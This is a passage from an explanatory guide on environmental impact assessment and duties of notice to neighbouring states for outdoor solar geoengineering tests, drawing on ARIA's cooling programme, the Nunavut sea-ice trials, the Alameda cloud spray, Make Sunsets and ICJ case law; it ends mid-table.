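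The official needs enough detail about the dose to check the arithmetic. For example, the company Real Ice pumps seawater onto Arctic sea ice in winter so that it freezes, thickens the ice and perhaps helps it last longer into the summer, when it would reflect sunlight. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds this work. Legal advice in ARIA's *Environmental Information Regulations 2004 ("EIR") Request* (2026) gives a rate of about 800 litres a minute for each pump, for up to seven hours a day over about 50 days. At that rate, one pump could raise at most 16,800 cubic metres of water, enough to cover the planned area of a quarter of a square kilometre to a depth of about 7 centimetres.

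Predictions of drift should include long-lasting effects as well as typical ones. ARIA's background paper in the same release reports that clouds altered by ship exhaust usually last a few hours, but that the extra droplets can take about 20 hours to fade to background levels. A wind of 7 metres per second would carry them about 500 kilometres in that time. The estimate for the North Sea test was based on four-hour tracks, so an EIA for that test should also include the 20-hour case.

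Health effects are usually worst close to the source. Suppose the coastal station sprays its daily tonne of salt over eight hours into the same wind. One kilometre away, in a plume 200 metres wide and 100 metres deep, the air would contain about 250 micrograms of salt per cubic metre, or about 80 averaged over the day. The World Health Organization's daily guideline for fine particles is 15. Sea salt is probably less harmful than smoke or exhaust, but the risk should be studied more closely before anyone puts a school there. Ten kilometres away, in a plume 1.5 kilometres wide and 500 metres deep, the daily average would be about 2. Breathing the salt would pose little risk to people across a border 20 kilometres away, though they might still lose rain.

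For a stratospheric release, the EIA should include an estimate of ozone loss. The applicant should also consider whether it needs to release anything. In one ARIA project, a solar-powered glider would carry milligrams of limestone and other minerals into the stratosphere in a container and bring them back for analysis. This would show how the minerals age, but not how a plume spreads.

An EIA that covers only the released material may miss the most serious danger. Harrison, for example, considers the environmental risk from his sea spray negligible, but says that his ship could hit a reef and spill oil.

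Stopping rules should be specific enough that two people watching the test would agree on when to stop. ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling* promises to halt a test if monitoring finds "any unexpected impacts", but people could disagree about which impacts were expected. Arctic Reflections, a Dutch company that also thickens sea ice, has a better rule for one hazard. If a polar bear comes near, all work stops until it has left. A cloud test could similarly stop if the salt concentration at the nearest house or the forecast length of a track exceeds a set limit.

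### Who should do the work

International law does not require an independent author for the assessment. In its 2001 articles, the International Law Commission left states to decide who carries it out, and operators often do so themselves. This is partly sensible because they know the equipment best, but they also want permission for the test, so someone else has to check their work.

The authority should choose the reviewers and pay them the same whatever they conclude. Reviewers need the raw data, because with only the applicant's summary they can check whether the argument is consistent but not whether the facts are right. They also need the right to publish, and they should disclose any financial interests, including patents like the one that caused problems for the SPICE project.

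### What national law adds

In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions, which can include grants and permits. An agency can skip the study if a test belongs to a category it regards as normally harmless. Otherwise it prepares a short environmental assessment, or a full impact statement if it expects significant effects. Amendments from 2023 let the applicant write either document, but the agency must supervise the work and independently evaluate the result.

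In 2025 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, withdrew the regulations that had given all federal agencies common rules for environmental studies since the 1970s. Agencies then adopted or revised their own procedures, so an applicant now has to check the procedures of the agency funding or licensing the test. In May 2025 the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a railway to carry crude oil out of Utah. The Court told judges to give agencies substantial deference on the scope of a study. It also held that the railway's regulator did not have to examine the oil wells and refineries at either end, because they were separate projects.

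An agency that funded Reflective's 10-tonne releases might therefore treat the 25,000-tonne test as a separate project and leave it out of its study. That could satisfy American law but fall short of customary law, which requires states to assess the cumulative effects of planned activities. The 2023 amendments also exclude agency decisions whose effects occur entirely outside American jurisdiction, although customary law mainly covers harm abroad.

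The Act does not apply to a private test that needs no federal money or permit. A separate 1971 law requires people who modify the weather to report to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, whose rules also cover releases meant to alter sunlight. They must normally report at least ten days beforehand, but the report does not replace an assessment.

The European Union's EIA Directive probably does not cover most flights and sprays, but it is a good model for governments writing their own rules. The developer must use competent experts and describe the alternatives it studied, how the environment would change without the project, and the risk of major accidents. The authority must have enough expertise to examine the report. If the authority is also the developer, the member state must separate the conflicting roles, which would matter for a public agency that both ran and licensed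 a test. But the report has to cover cumulative effects only with "existing and/or approved projects", so it could leave out a later stage that nobody has approved yet.

### ARIA's outdoor tests

ARIA has set its own conditions for the five outdoor tests in its £56.8 million cooling programme. It requires an independent environmental and legal assessment, published before the test begins, and engagement with people living nearby. An independent Oversight Committee then reviews the plans, and ARIA's chief executive makes the decision.

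Tests must also be as small as possible while still giving a statistically reliable answer. ARIA's background paper suggests an upper limit of about 10 kilometres across and short periods such as 24 hours, on the reasoning that weather systems about 1,000 kilometres across would soon swamp the disturbance. The effects must fade within 24 hours or be fully reversible, but they could still reach another country, because a plume can cross a border well within a day.

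When asked for its safety studies, ARIA said it had finalised assessments for only one test, on thickening sea ice. The statuses below are from August 2026.

| Test | Place | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Thickening sea ice | Nunavut, northern Canada | Began in January 2026 |
| Sea spray over a reef | Great Barrier Reef, Australia | Continues an earlier Australian programme |
| Sea spray from Britain | Site not chosen | No outdoor test before 2028, and only with more funding |
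| Electric charge in fog | Britain, site not chosen | Equipment trials due in winter 2026; charging fog in winter 2027 if approved |
| Minerals in a sealed container | Britain or abroad | Design and choice of site |

Mark Symes, who directs the programme, wrote in *Exploring Climate Cooling* in April 2026 that further outdoor work on the reef was planned for the coming years (Symes, 2026). ARIA describes the first British spray tests as bursts of five to ten minutes and the fog test as covering an area about the size of a football field.

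The sea-ice project has two field teams, Real Ice near Cambridge Bay and Arctic Reflections near Qikiqtarjuaq on Baffin Island. In Nunavut, a planning commission receives every proposal and refers some to the Nunavut Impact Review Board for screening. The Board screened Real Ice's project in October 2023, decided it did not need a full review and recommended 32 conditions. In August 2025 the commission exempted the 2026 season from new screening because it considered the project's general scope unchanged.

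ARIA counts the Board's screening as the independent environmental impact assessment it had promised. The Board is independent of the researchers, and customary law would probably not require more for a test on a quarter of a square kilometre of ice. But a screening is not a full assessment, so ARIA's description overstates what the public received.

Arctic Reflections did produce an EIA in October 2025, but wrote it itself. The company planned to work on one square kilometre for about four weeks, and compared the impact to that of building an ice road. It expected no significant harm, partly because February is before the seals' pupping season and the spring algal bloom. It called this a period of low biological activity, but reported in an annex that Arctic cod spawn most in January and February. The company relied on the distance to known spawning grounds, which may well be enough, but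 an independent author would probably have put this in the conclusion. The Board screened this project too and recommended approval.

ARIA's Oversight Committee (2025) backed funding for both teams on 9 December 2025, on condition that ARIA confirmed they were complying with the law, including Indigenous rights. The committee stressed that checking legal compliance was not its job. The chief executive approved the funding on 18 December and ordered an independent legal review.

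The Canadian law firm Willms & Shier finished its review of Real Ice on 23 December and of Arctic Reflections on 29 January 2026, and found that both had the necessary permits. It noticed that Real Ice's research licence cited the wrong screening file, which bound the company to conditions written for someone else's project on Baffin Island. Arctic Reflections had already dropped a plan to leave floating instruments out in summer, after Transport Canada commented on it. These corrections were useful, but the lawyers worked from facts the teams supplied, and the Oversight Committee also trusted the teams' information to be complete.

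Local consultations influenced the choice of test sites. On 10 September 2025, Arctic Reflections met the hunters' organisation and the hamlet council in Qikiqtarjuaq and agreed to move its preferred site. According to ARIA's *Re-thickening Arctic Sea Ice (RASI)*, this was to avoid disturbing areas where seals give birth. Real Ice chose its site with the hunters' organisation in Cambridge Bay, which wrote a letter of support. In 2018, Frumhoff and Stephens had found no process for obtaining informed consent to atmospheric tests from governments or the public. The Nunavut consultations show that such a process can work for people living near a small test on the ice, although obtaining consent for a plume that crosses several countries would be harder.

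The Oversight Committee also wanted ARIA to seek consent from the Inuit Circumpolar Council, which represents Inuit in several countries, and from Canada's national Inuit organisation. It suggested that ARIA consider postponing the tests if the two organisations had not consented by the starting date. In ARIA's *Re-thickening Arctic Sea Ice (RASi) outdoor experiment series, January* (2025), the chief executive told staff to make their best efforts to consult both before the start but did not require their consent. He was satisfied with the consent of the two communities. Real Ice was due to begin about four weeks later, which left little time for serious discussion with organisations of that size.

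*First experiment to thicken Arctic ice with seawater shows promise* (Pare, July 2026) reported encouraging field results but serious doubt about whether anyone could use the method on a large scale.

### The cloud spray at Alameda

On 2 April 2024, University of Washington researchers began using a device to spray tiny sea-salt particles across the flight deck of the USS Hornet, a retired aircraft carrier that is now a museum in Alameda, California. Urban@UW's *Cloud brightening study in California is halted by local officials* calls it the first outdoor test of such a device in the United States. The team wanted to see how the particles travelled and spread. In a statement quoted by CBS News, it said the test was not designed to alter clouds or the local weather.

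The city, which leases the pier to the museum, stopped the test in early May. It cited possible health concerns and, according to Alameda Post's *Council Votes Unanimously to End Climate Experiment*, a breach of the museum's lease. It started its own review only after stopping the test. City of Alameda's *City responds to questions* explains that the city was checking whether the spray's chemicals were hazardous when people or animals inhaled them, or when they landed on the ground or in the bay. The city had seen no sign of danger from the earlier spraying.

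Later that month, the city manager's report found no measurable risk to health or the environment. City staff recommended letting the test continue, possibly with air monitors at the site, but the council voted unanimously on 5 June to end it. The City of Alameda's *City statement regarding small-scale atmospheric studies* lists the council's concerns: the researchers had not told the city or the public beforehand or approached the regional air and water regulators, the health effects needed more analysis, and the spraying was close to the public, especially young people.

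The review took less than a month, so the researchers could have arranged it before they began. An earlier review might not have saved the test, because some opponents, according to SRM360, objected to solar geoengineering itself. But the council would have had to argue about solar geoengineering or the evidence instead of the missing notice. International law added almost no duties, since a little salt in San Francisco Bay could not significantly harm Mexico, some 700 kilometres away.

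### How a poor assessment shows

An assessment done after the test has started is the easiest failure to spot, because an official can compare the date of the study with the dates of the permit and the first release. In Alameda, the city reviewed the test about a month after the first spray.

The official should also check an old study, because it may describe a different test. When the Nunavut board screened Real Ice in 2023, a federal department asked for more information about the hydrogen fuel for the pump. The 2026 plan used battery-powered pumps, which probably made the test safer. The official should still list what has changed since the last screening and explain why the changes do not matter.

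An assessment that covers only domestic effects usually has maps that stop at the border and lists no foreign bodies among those consulted. Arctic Reflections studied the wildlife and hunting around Qikiqtarjuaq, as Canadian regulators would expect. Greenland is more than 400 kilometres away across the Davis Strait, but it shares polar bear populations with Canada. One square kilometre of thicker ice would not significantly harm those bears, and the company could have explained this in a short paragraph. Leaving out cross-border effects would be a serious defect in an assessment of a cloud test near a border.

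Noticing that an applicant has assessed one stage but not the next takes more work. The official should compare the EIA with the applicant's funding proposals, website and talks to investors. The Arctic Reflections EIA covers work in February 2026, but Willms & Shier recorded that the company planned to repeat it in 2027. A poster by the Centre for Climate Repair (2025), the Cambridge centre behind the wider project, lists "Large-scale Regional Application of Arctic Ice Thickening" among the options it will study. The Oversight Committee thought that the partners' stated ambitions implied possible effects across borders, even though the present tests were small.

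The applicant does not have to assess ice thickening across a whole region before it pumps water onto one square kilometre. Nobody yet knows what the larger project would look like, though the Cambridge centre plans to model it. But the applicant should state in the EIA what the next stage is, how large it is likely to be and what would require a new assessment. Otherwise a government can keep calling each stage research. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) describes three simulated negotiations on stratospheric aerosol injection in which participants playing governments similarly used the lack of an agreed line between research and deployment to protect experiments at home.

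*Advisory Parameters for Arctic Climate Intervention Assessments Report 2026* (Steinberg and Chuffart, 2026) offers questions that an official could use when drafting the terms of an EIA. Some concern scope, such as how large an area to consider and how early in a technology's development to begin. Others concern procedure, including who defines the risk and whether affected groups have real authority. The rest cover substance, from environmental harm and justice to what happens if people cannot agree. The questions are not intended as a ready-made toolkit, so each authority has to set its own thresholds. For the sea-ice tests, an authority could require a new assessment before either team treated more than one square kilometre, the largest area in ARIA's current plans.

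## Notifying and consulting other states

If the environmental impact assessment (EIA) confirms that a test might significantly harm another state, the host state has to tell that state and be ready to discuss the risk. Articles 8 to 13 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention give the fullest instructions for doing so. They are not binding, and some details, such as a wait of up to six months for a reply, go further than any customary rule the International Court of Justice has recognised. They are still a good checklist, because an affected state would find it hard to fault the procedure of a government that followed them.

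### Which tests call for notice

A dispute over the Silala, a small river that flows from Bolivia into Chile, led the Court to explain when notice is due. Chile complained that Bolivia had refused to share information about projects near the river: a fish farm, a weir, a mineral water bottling plant, ten small houses and a military post. Neither country had joined the 1997 United Nations convention on shared rivers, so the judges applied customary law.

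In the ICJ case *Status and Use of the Silala* (2022), Chile argued that custom requires a state to notify its neighbour of any plan that may affect a shared river, for better or worse. The Court rejected this because it found no general practice of states to support it. This was the Court's first ruling on the point, according to the International Water Law Project's *Preliminary reflections on the ICJ decision* (2022). Chile also argued that notice is due for any "significant adverse effect", which the International Law Commission had meant as a lower threshold than "significant harm". The Court kept to its earlier rule that custom requires notice only when there is a risk of significant harm.

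Bolivia had never built the fish farm, the weir or the bottling plant, and nobody had lived in the houses. Only the military post was in use, and Chile did not allege that it put the river at risk. The Court found that Bolivia had not breached its duty to notify and consult.

A state therefore cannot insist on notice of a one-kilogram balloon release just because some of the dust will drift over its territory. The judges added that they would have needed to examine whether Bolivia assessed the risk objectively only if one of its projects had posed a risk of significant harm. A government would therefore probably not lose a case solely for failing to screen a harmless test, but Costa Rica's experience shows why it should still keep a written record.

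Some water lawyers think the ruling weakened the duty to cooperate by reducing it to a means of preventing significant harm. Their criticism has some force for outdoor tests, because a neighbouring state often needs the host state's data to find out whether the risk is significant. The judges invited Bolivia and Chile to keep consulting each other, but the invitation was not binding.

### Notice before the permit

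Notice is of little use once the host state has decided. In the 2010 Pulp Mills case, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) compared when Uruguay issued its permits with when it sent Argentina the EIAs.

| Mill | First environmental permit | EIA sent to Argentina |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish-backed mill, later abandoned | 9 October 2003 | 27 October and 7 November 2003 |
| Finnish mill | 14 February 2005 | August 2005 to January 2006 |

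Uruguay sent Argentina the EIAs and informed the two countries' joint river commission too late. Argentina should have received the EIAs before Uruguay decided whether the mills were environmentally acceptable, so that it could help make sure they were complete. Uruguay had to inform the commission once the plans were developed enough for a preliminary view of the risk. At the latest, this meant after the company applied for its first permit but before the government decided on the application.

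Uruguay replied that the companies had themselves told the river commission about the mills. The judges held that information from companies or other private sources could not replace notice from the government. By the same reasoning, a research team does not give notice on the host state's behalf by emailing colleagues across the border or briefing a foreign ministry on its own initiative.

During the talks, Uruguay could not build the mills or authorise anyone else to build them. It accepted that international law generally forbids going ahead with a project during negotiations, but said that preparatory work such as laying foundations was allowed. The judges disagreed because the foundations were part of the mill. Building the spraying station for a cloud test while the neighbouring state is still reading the EIA would be equivalent. Measuring rainfall beforehand seems different, because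 the measurements are useful even if the test never happens.

These duties came from the 1975 river treaty, which allowed 30 days for the commission's preliminary view, 180 days for the other country's reply and another 180 for negotiation. Customary law sets no such deadlines, but the ICJ described the treaty as fully in keeping with international law on the subject, and it relied on the general principle of good faith to explain why talks are pointless if building has already begun. A host state that issued a permit before notifying its neighbour would have difficulty distinguishing its conduct from Uruguay's.

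### What to send and how long to wait

Under Article 8, the host state must give the affected state timely notice of the risk, along with the assessment and the available technical information it is based on. The International Law Commission explains that this information includes the raw data and the analysis that led the host state to conclude there was a risk. For a cloud test, the host state should send the rainfall records, wind data and model results, and the calculation used to estimate the loss of rain from them. The host state does not have to commission new studies for its neighbour, but it must send any further data that become available later.

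Article 14 allows a government to withhold information vital to national security or to protecting industrial secrets, provided that it cooperates in good faith and shares as much as it can. A government might reasonably withhold a nozzle's design, but it could hardly withhold the droplet size or the name of the material, since nobody can judge the risk without them.

The host state may not decide whether to authorise the activity until the affected state has replied, for up to six months. A reply after two weeks ends the wait. If no reply comes in six months, the host state may make its decision, but the Commission did not say that silence amounts to consent. (The treaty on the River Uruguay was more generous to the builder: a country that did not answer within 180 days lost its chance to hold up the works.)

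A six-month wait after notice is long for a test that may last only a few weeks. If a government gives notice in April, the team cannot count on a permit before October, which is too late to study summer clouds. The Espoo Convention lets the host state set the deadline for a reply, and an official working under customary law may want to set one of 30 days. That is reasonable if the neighbour agrees, or if the test carries so little risk that notice is only a courtesy. Otherwise the neighbour can fairly object that it needs more time to do its own work before answering.

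Article 13 requires the states concerned to tell the people likely to be affected, on both sides of the border, about the activity, the risk and the possible harm, and to find out what they think. The affected state is supposed to inform its own public before it replies to the notice, which for a cloud test might mean meeting farmers in several districts. Leaflets alone would not be enough, because the Commission considered that informing people without asking for their views would defeat the purpose. The Commission left the method to each government.

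### Consultation without a veto

The Arbitral Tribunal's *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957) is the leading decision on what happens if the neighbour objects. The lake, in the French Pyrenees, drained into the River Carol, which flows for about 25 kilometres through France before entering Spain, where farmers used it for irrigation. France wanted to enlarge the lake from 17 to 70 million cubic metres, send the water down the other side of the mountains to generate electricity, and return an equal amount to the Carol through a tunnel.

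In 1953 France offered to return only as much water as the Spanish users needed. Spain asked for talks, and by January 1954 France had changed the plan so that it would return all the water. Spain still objected, arguing that under both an 1866 treaty between the two countries and general international law, France could not start work without Spain's agreement.

The tribunal found no rule requiring France to obtain Spain's agreement. Such a rule would have let Spain block the project for any reason, and the arbitrators would accept so serious a restriction on sovereignty only on clear and convincing evidence. Under international practice, states must instead try to reach an agreement through genuine negotiation. A state can violate that obligation by breaking off talks without justification, causing abnormal delays, ignoring agreed procedures, or systematically refusing to consider the other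 side's proposals or interests.

France lost on some points. It had argued that it owed Spanish farmers no duties under the relevant article of the treaty because the project could not harm them. The tribunal held that France could not decide this alone and that Spain was entitled to insist on notice. France also had to consider every Spanish interest that the works might affect, even one that was not a legal right, and show a real concern to reconcile those interests with its own. The treaty required notice of any works that might change the river's course or volume, which is a lower threshold than the one the ICJ later found in customary law.

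One of Spain's arguments resembles a common objection to geoengineering research. Spain feared that the new works would give France the physical means to cut off the river, whatever France promised. The tribunal answered that no rule forbids a state from acquiring means that it could use to injure its neighbour if it broke its word, and that bad faith is not presumed. A government that objects to a small test because it would bring the host state closer to controlling the climate would probably receive the same answer, though its concern may still be a good reason for a treaty.

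Articles 9 and 10 of the Commission's text build on the award. Either state may ask for consultations, and the two must agree at the start on a reasonable period for them. The states look for preventive measures that both can accept, based on an "equitable balance of interests". If they cannot agree, the host state may go ahead, but it must still take the other's interests into account, and the affected state keeps whatever rights it had.

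Article 10 lists the main factors to weigh. Suppose the coastal station 20 kilometres from the border gives notice of its 90 days of spraying, and the neighbouring state replies that losing 6 per cent of its rain, the worst credible estimate, would hurt its farmers.

- **Risk and the means of preventing it.** The host state could offer to spray only when the wind blows away from the border. If that left 30 days out of 90, the uncertainty in the results would grow by the square root of three, or about 1.7 times. The team could make up the difference over two more summers.
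- **Importance of the activity.** The host state may count the value of the data. It should not count the benefit of cooling the planet, because the test will not do that.
- **Harm to the environment and the chance of restoring it.** A protected bog downwind may take years to recover from a dry summer, while a field can be sown again.
- **Who pays.** The operator or the host state normally bears the cost of prevention. If the neighbour wants more protection than the law demands, such as a dense network of rain gauges, its willingness to share the cost becomes relevant.
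- **Cost and alternatives.** The host state should consider whether the team could work on another stretch of coast, or get the same answer from the exhaust of passing ships.
- **The neighbour's own standards.** If the affected state allows cloud seeding close to the same border, its objection is harder to take seriously.

The factors have no fixed weights. The host state can show that it has considered them by answering each objection in writing, with reasons, and recording which changes it made. Some objections leave little room for adjustment, such as a government's opposition on principle to all solar geoengineering. The host state still has to listen and reply, but after a reasonable period it may decide whether to proceed.

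### When a state hears about a test from the news

Under Article 11, a state that has received no notice but believes a test puts it at risk may ask the host state to apply Article 8. The requesting state must explain and document its grounds.

The Commission does not assume that the host state has done anything wrong, since that state may have assessed the risk in good faith and found nothing to report. But the host state must reconsider, and if it still thinks that no notice is due, it must say so within a reasonable time and give documented reasons of its own. For the one-kilogram balloon flight, it could simply send the screening record. If the other state is still dissatisfied, it can require prompt consultations.

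During those talks, the host state must, if asked, arrange feasible measures to reduce the risk and, "where appropriate", suspend the activity for a reasonable period. The phrase "where appropriate" is open to dispute. Suspension seems appropriate when the objecting state has produced a credible estimate of harm and the test would end before the talks do, but excessive when a state with no evidence asks for a pause a day before launch. Customary law may not go as far as Article 11, and the tribunal in the Lac Lanoux case held that a state need not stop work merely because another state disputes its right to do it. But the Commission's procedure is fair to both sides, and refusing even to answer a documented request would look like bad faith.

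### Effects without an identifiable victim

The procedure depends on the host state knowing which states to notify. For a large release into the stratosphere, it may know only that rainfall will probably shift somewhere, and models may differ on which countries would be affected.

The International Law Commission says that if a government has tried diligently but cannot identify every affected state before it authorises an activity, it must notify the others once it learns who they are. This works for a factory whose pollution turns up in an unexpected river, but it works badly for particles that stay aloft for a year. Nobody can retrieve the particles by the time the other states are notified, and a country that has had a dry season may never be able to prove that the test caused it.

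The Corfu Channel case suggests a better approach, since Albania should have warned shipping in general as well as the approaching warships. A state hosting a large stratospheric test could warn every government of the risk and write separately to those it identifies through modelling as being at particular risk. The analogy is imperfect because the ships were heading for a known danger in a known place. But uncertainty about who will be harmed is a poor reason to tell nobody, especially since the 2025 advisory opinion confirmed that states also owe a duty towards the climate system.

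A host state could give notice in three ways.

| Method | What it does well | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Direct letters to particular states | Starts the period for a reply and leads to real talks | Misses states that nobody expected to be affected |
| A circular to all states through an international body | Reaches every government at once | No body has a mandate to run the procedure for these tests |
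| A public register | Reaches researchers, journalists and overlooked states, and helps with adding up releases | No government has to read it |

Direct letters suit a cloud test near a border, where one or two countries bear almost all the risk. For the 25,000-tonne release that Reflective has described, the host state would also need to send a circular. The Commission accepted that governments may exchange information through competent international organizations when it matters to many states. This concerned information shared during an activity, but the method also makes sense for the first notice.

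The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) has expertise in weather, and the secretariat of the ozone treaties serves almost every state. Neither has a procedure for collecting objections to a solar geoengineering test, so the host state would have to set the deadline and organise the talks itself. Separate consultations would soon become unmanageable. If 40 governments asked for two days each, the meetings would take 80 working days, or 16 weeks. Regional meetings would be more practical, as long as the countries most at risk could also ask for separate talks.

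A register should not be the only form of notice for a test that carries a real risk. In the Pulp Mills case, information that reached the river commission from private sources did not count as notice, and the ICJ cited an earlier ruling that press reports could not fulfil a state's treaty duty to give reasons. A government's register entry is more official than a newspaper article, but the affected state still has to discover the risk for itself. If screening has shown a test to be harmless, a register entry is enough and goes beyond what customary law requires. It also gives a doubtful neighbour the facts it needs to make a documented request under Article 11.

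### Notice systems for weather modification

Cloud seeding, in which operators release particles into clouds to produce rain or suppress hail, raises a similar problem because it can affect people across a border. In the 1970s, several governments set up systems for exchanging information about it.

| System | Who must report or notify | When | Use for solar geoengineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Weather Modification Reporting Act (1971) | Operators, to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) | Normally at least ten days before starting | Make Sunsets has filed reports |
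| Agreement between Canada and the United States (1975) | Each government, to the other | Before the start whenever possible | None known |
| Provisions of the UN Environment Programme (1980), not binding | States, to other concerned states | In adequate time | None known |

#### The American reporting rules

The 1971 Act is a domestic US law and gives other countries no rights. NOAA's rules require operators, including those who intend to alter sunlight, to report in advance, keep records and file further reports later. The maximum fine is $10,000. NOAA publishes the reports but does not issue permits, and an operator that has filed a report need not wait for anyone's approval. The Act does not cover work that people do solely as federal employees or contractors.

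#### Canada and the United States

Under the agreement with Canada, this domestic reporting becomes notice between states. The *Agreement Between Canada and the United States of America* (Government of Canada, 1975) defines weather modification as activities intended to produce artificial changes in the "composition, behaviour, or dynamics of the atmosphere". A stratospheric release fits this definition even if the team only wants to watch how droplets merge, because the team is still deliberately changing the composition of the air. A cloud-brightening test also fits.

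The agreement covers any such activity within 200 miles of the border, whatever its size. A one-kilogram release near Seattle, which is about 100 miles from Canada, would be covered even though customary international law does not require notice of it. Beyond 200 miles, the agreement applies only if one of the governments judges that the activity may significantly affect the atmosphere over the other country.

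When a private operator reports to NOAA, the agency is expected to pass the information to its Canadian counterpart within five working days, and before the activity starts if possible. If the operator gives only the minimum ten days' notice and NOAA takes all five working days, or one calendar week, Canada has three days left. That is too little time for a study, but the two sides could still talk by telephone, which the agreement expressly allows in urgent cases. When a government runs the activity itself, it must fully inform the other government before the activity starts, and as far in advance as it can.

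Either government can request consultations, and the other must start them promptly, but the agreement does not oblige anyone to suspend a test in the meantime. The agency can also withhold whatever it considers proprietary and has no duty to share as much as possible, so the exception is wider than the Commission's. The two governments stated that the agreement does not imply any general rule of international law. An affected state elsewhere could still cite it as an example of what neighbours can agree to, since it sets no threshold of harm to dispute and both agencies know whom to contact.

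#### The 1980 provisions

*Weather modification* (1980) contains the provisions on cooperation between states that the Governing Council of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) adopted on 29 April 1980. Experts designated by governments had prepared a draft in Geneva the previous September. In the WMO/UNEP *Draft Document Concerning Co-operation Between States in Weather Modification* (1979), they recommended that states notify all concerned states, directly or through the WMO, of activities likely to have an effect in those states' territory. States should also assess the environmental consequences, share the results and consult on request.

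The experts did not require an "effect" to be significant, so the draft covers more activities than the customary duty to notify does. But they wrote only what states "should" do, and qualified the advice on notice with "to the extent possible". They also wanted states to avoid unreasonable delay in both the talks and the weather modification itself.

Their definition covers changes to the atmosphere "for purposes such as" altering rain or cloud cover, calming storms, suppressing hail and clearing fog. Cloud brightening is similar to these purposes. Reflecting sunlight from the stratosphere is not listed, but the words "such as" mean the definition could still cover it. According to UNEP's report of the Geneva meeting, Brazil's representative thought too little was known about weather modification to draw up principles of conduct, and he proposed calling the text general guidelines instead.

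The 1980 provisions are little known, but they are a useful starting point for solar geoengineering because they already name the WMO as a channel and link notification to assessment. A government would still have to decide to use them.

### Make Sunsets

Make Sunsets, which sells "cooling credits" for reflecting sunlight, has tested these systems more than any other company. In 2022 its co-founder Luke Iseman released two weather balloons in Baja California, in north-western Mexico. Each carried a few grams of sulphur dioxide, but he had no instruments to show what happened to the gas.

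Mexico's environment ministry announced its planned ban in January 2023. It complained that the company had acted without prior notice and without the consent of the government or surrounding communities, and it cited the biodiversity convention's decision on geoengineering.

Nobody had asked the Mexican authorities for a permit before the test. The ministry's complaint was not about notice between states. Mexico was the host state, so any duty to warn other countries would have been its own, and ten grams of sulphur dioxide could not have harmed any of them. By the Pinatubo formula, the worldwide forcing would be less than two trillionths of a watt per square metre. Without a permit application, a government has nothing to screen, and it cannot notify anyone of a test it does not know about. If the balloons had carried something dangerous, Mexico's neighbours would also have learned of it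 from the press.

The company then moved its launches to the United States, beginning in Nevada in early 2023, and filed reports with NOAA. Nevada is about 480 miles from Canada at its nearest point. At that distance, the 1975 agreement would have required NOAA to pass the reports on only if one of the governments thought the balloons might significantly affect Canadian air, and neither had reason to think so.

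In April 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates sulphur dioxide as an air pollutant, demanded information from the company and gave it 30 days to answer. Its questions included where the launches took place, where the gas came from and whether the company had contacted any air regulator. That the EPA still had to ask such basic questions two years after the first American launches suggests that a report to one agency does not reliably reach another in the same government, let alone a foreign ministry. An office that receives reports about tests should have standing instructions on whom to forward them to.

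Neither government's response put the company out of business. *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman 2026) reported on 2 December that the company had 13 months of cash left.

### A model notice and timetable

In the coastal station example, the research group wants to spray for 90 days, from 1 June to 29 August, and the host state's EIA has found a risk of significant harm to farms across the border. The foreign ministry could send a notice like this one, with the EIA attached.

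| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Activity | Research on low clouds, using sea salt sprayed from a coastal station 20 kilometres from your border |
| Amount and dates | One tonne of salt a day, over eight hours, from 1 June to 29 August |
| Possible effects in your territory | Loss of seasonal rainfall: best estimate 0.2 per cent, with credible estimates of up to 6 per cent. Salt in the air: below 2 micrograms per cubic metre on a daily average |
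| What we do not know | How long the brightened clouds last in humid weather, and how much drizzle they lose |
| Measures we propose | No spraying when forecasts show treated cloud reaching your farmland before it rains, or while your nearest reservoir is below an agreed level |
| Enclosed | The EIA, rainfall and wind records, model results, and a summary in your language |
| Decision to be taken | An environmental permit. We have not decided whether to grant it, and nobody will build the station before we do |
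| Your reply | By 15 March, or sooner if you can. Please say whether you want consultations and what your public thinks |
| Contact | A named official, with a telephone number that someone answers during spraying |

The reservoir rule depends on how dry the area is, whatever the cause, because nobody could distinguish a 6 per cent loss of rain due to spraying from ordinary variation in one season.

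The timetable has to begin more than a year before the first spray.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March, the year before | Early letter describing the idea and asking for the neighbour's rainfall records and crop calendar |
| 31 August | The EIA is complete |
| 15 September | Formal notice, with the EIA and data |
| 15 September to 15 March | The affected state studies the documents, asks its public and replies; the host state collects comments at home |
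| 16 March to 30 April | Consultations, if the affected state wants them |
| 7 May | Decision, sent to the affected state with reasons and an answer to each objection |
| 8 to 31 May | The group installs a prefabricated spraying unit and tests the telephone line |
| 1 June to 29 August | Spraying, with rain-gauge readings exchanged every day |
| 30 November | The group publishes its results, and both governments decide whether to keep exchanging data |

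The law does not require the early letter at that stage, but the letter gives the group data for the EIA and the neighbour 15 months' warning. The daily exchange of readings follows Article 12, under which both states must share information relevant to preventing harm while the activity continues, and afterwards for as long as they consider it appropriate. Because this duty also binds the affected state, if its farmers report an unusual dry spell in July, it should tell the other state promptly rather than save the evidence for a lawsuit.

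If the neighbour replied in November that it was content with the proposed measures, the host state could decide before Christmas and the group would have plenty of time to build. Delay is more likely to cause problems. If the EIA were two months late and the notice went out on 15 November, the reply might not arrive until 15 May, leaving 17 days for consultations, the decision and the installation. The host state should then postpone the test until the following summer, or ask the neighbour whether it would accept a shorter run in August.

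## Judging whether a state complied, and what follows if it did not

Suppose the coastal station 20 kilometres from the border starts spraying on 1 June, and the neighbouring government first reads about it in a newspaper a week later. It writes to the host state, documents its concerns and gets no useful answer. To go to court, it must choose which breach to allege, and a missing environmental impact assessment (EIA) is far easier to prove than a loss of rain caused by the spraying.

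### What each side must produce

At the International Court of Justice, whoever asserts a fact normally has to prove it. Applied strictly, this rule would make an affected state prove that another government has no record of following the required procedures. The Court faced a similar problem in a 2010 case about Ahmadou Sadio Diallo, a Guinean businessman whom the Democratic Republic of the Congo had expelled. It reasoned that a public authority can usually produce documents to show that it followed a procedure, so the other side should not have to prove that the authority failed to do so.

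A missing assessment does not by itself prove a breach, though. Costa Rica lost the case over its road only because the judges were satisfied that the road had posed a risk, so the affected state needs its own evidence of risk.

| Issue | What the affected state must show | What the host state should produce |
|---|---|---|
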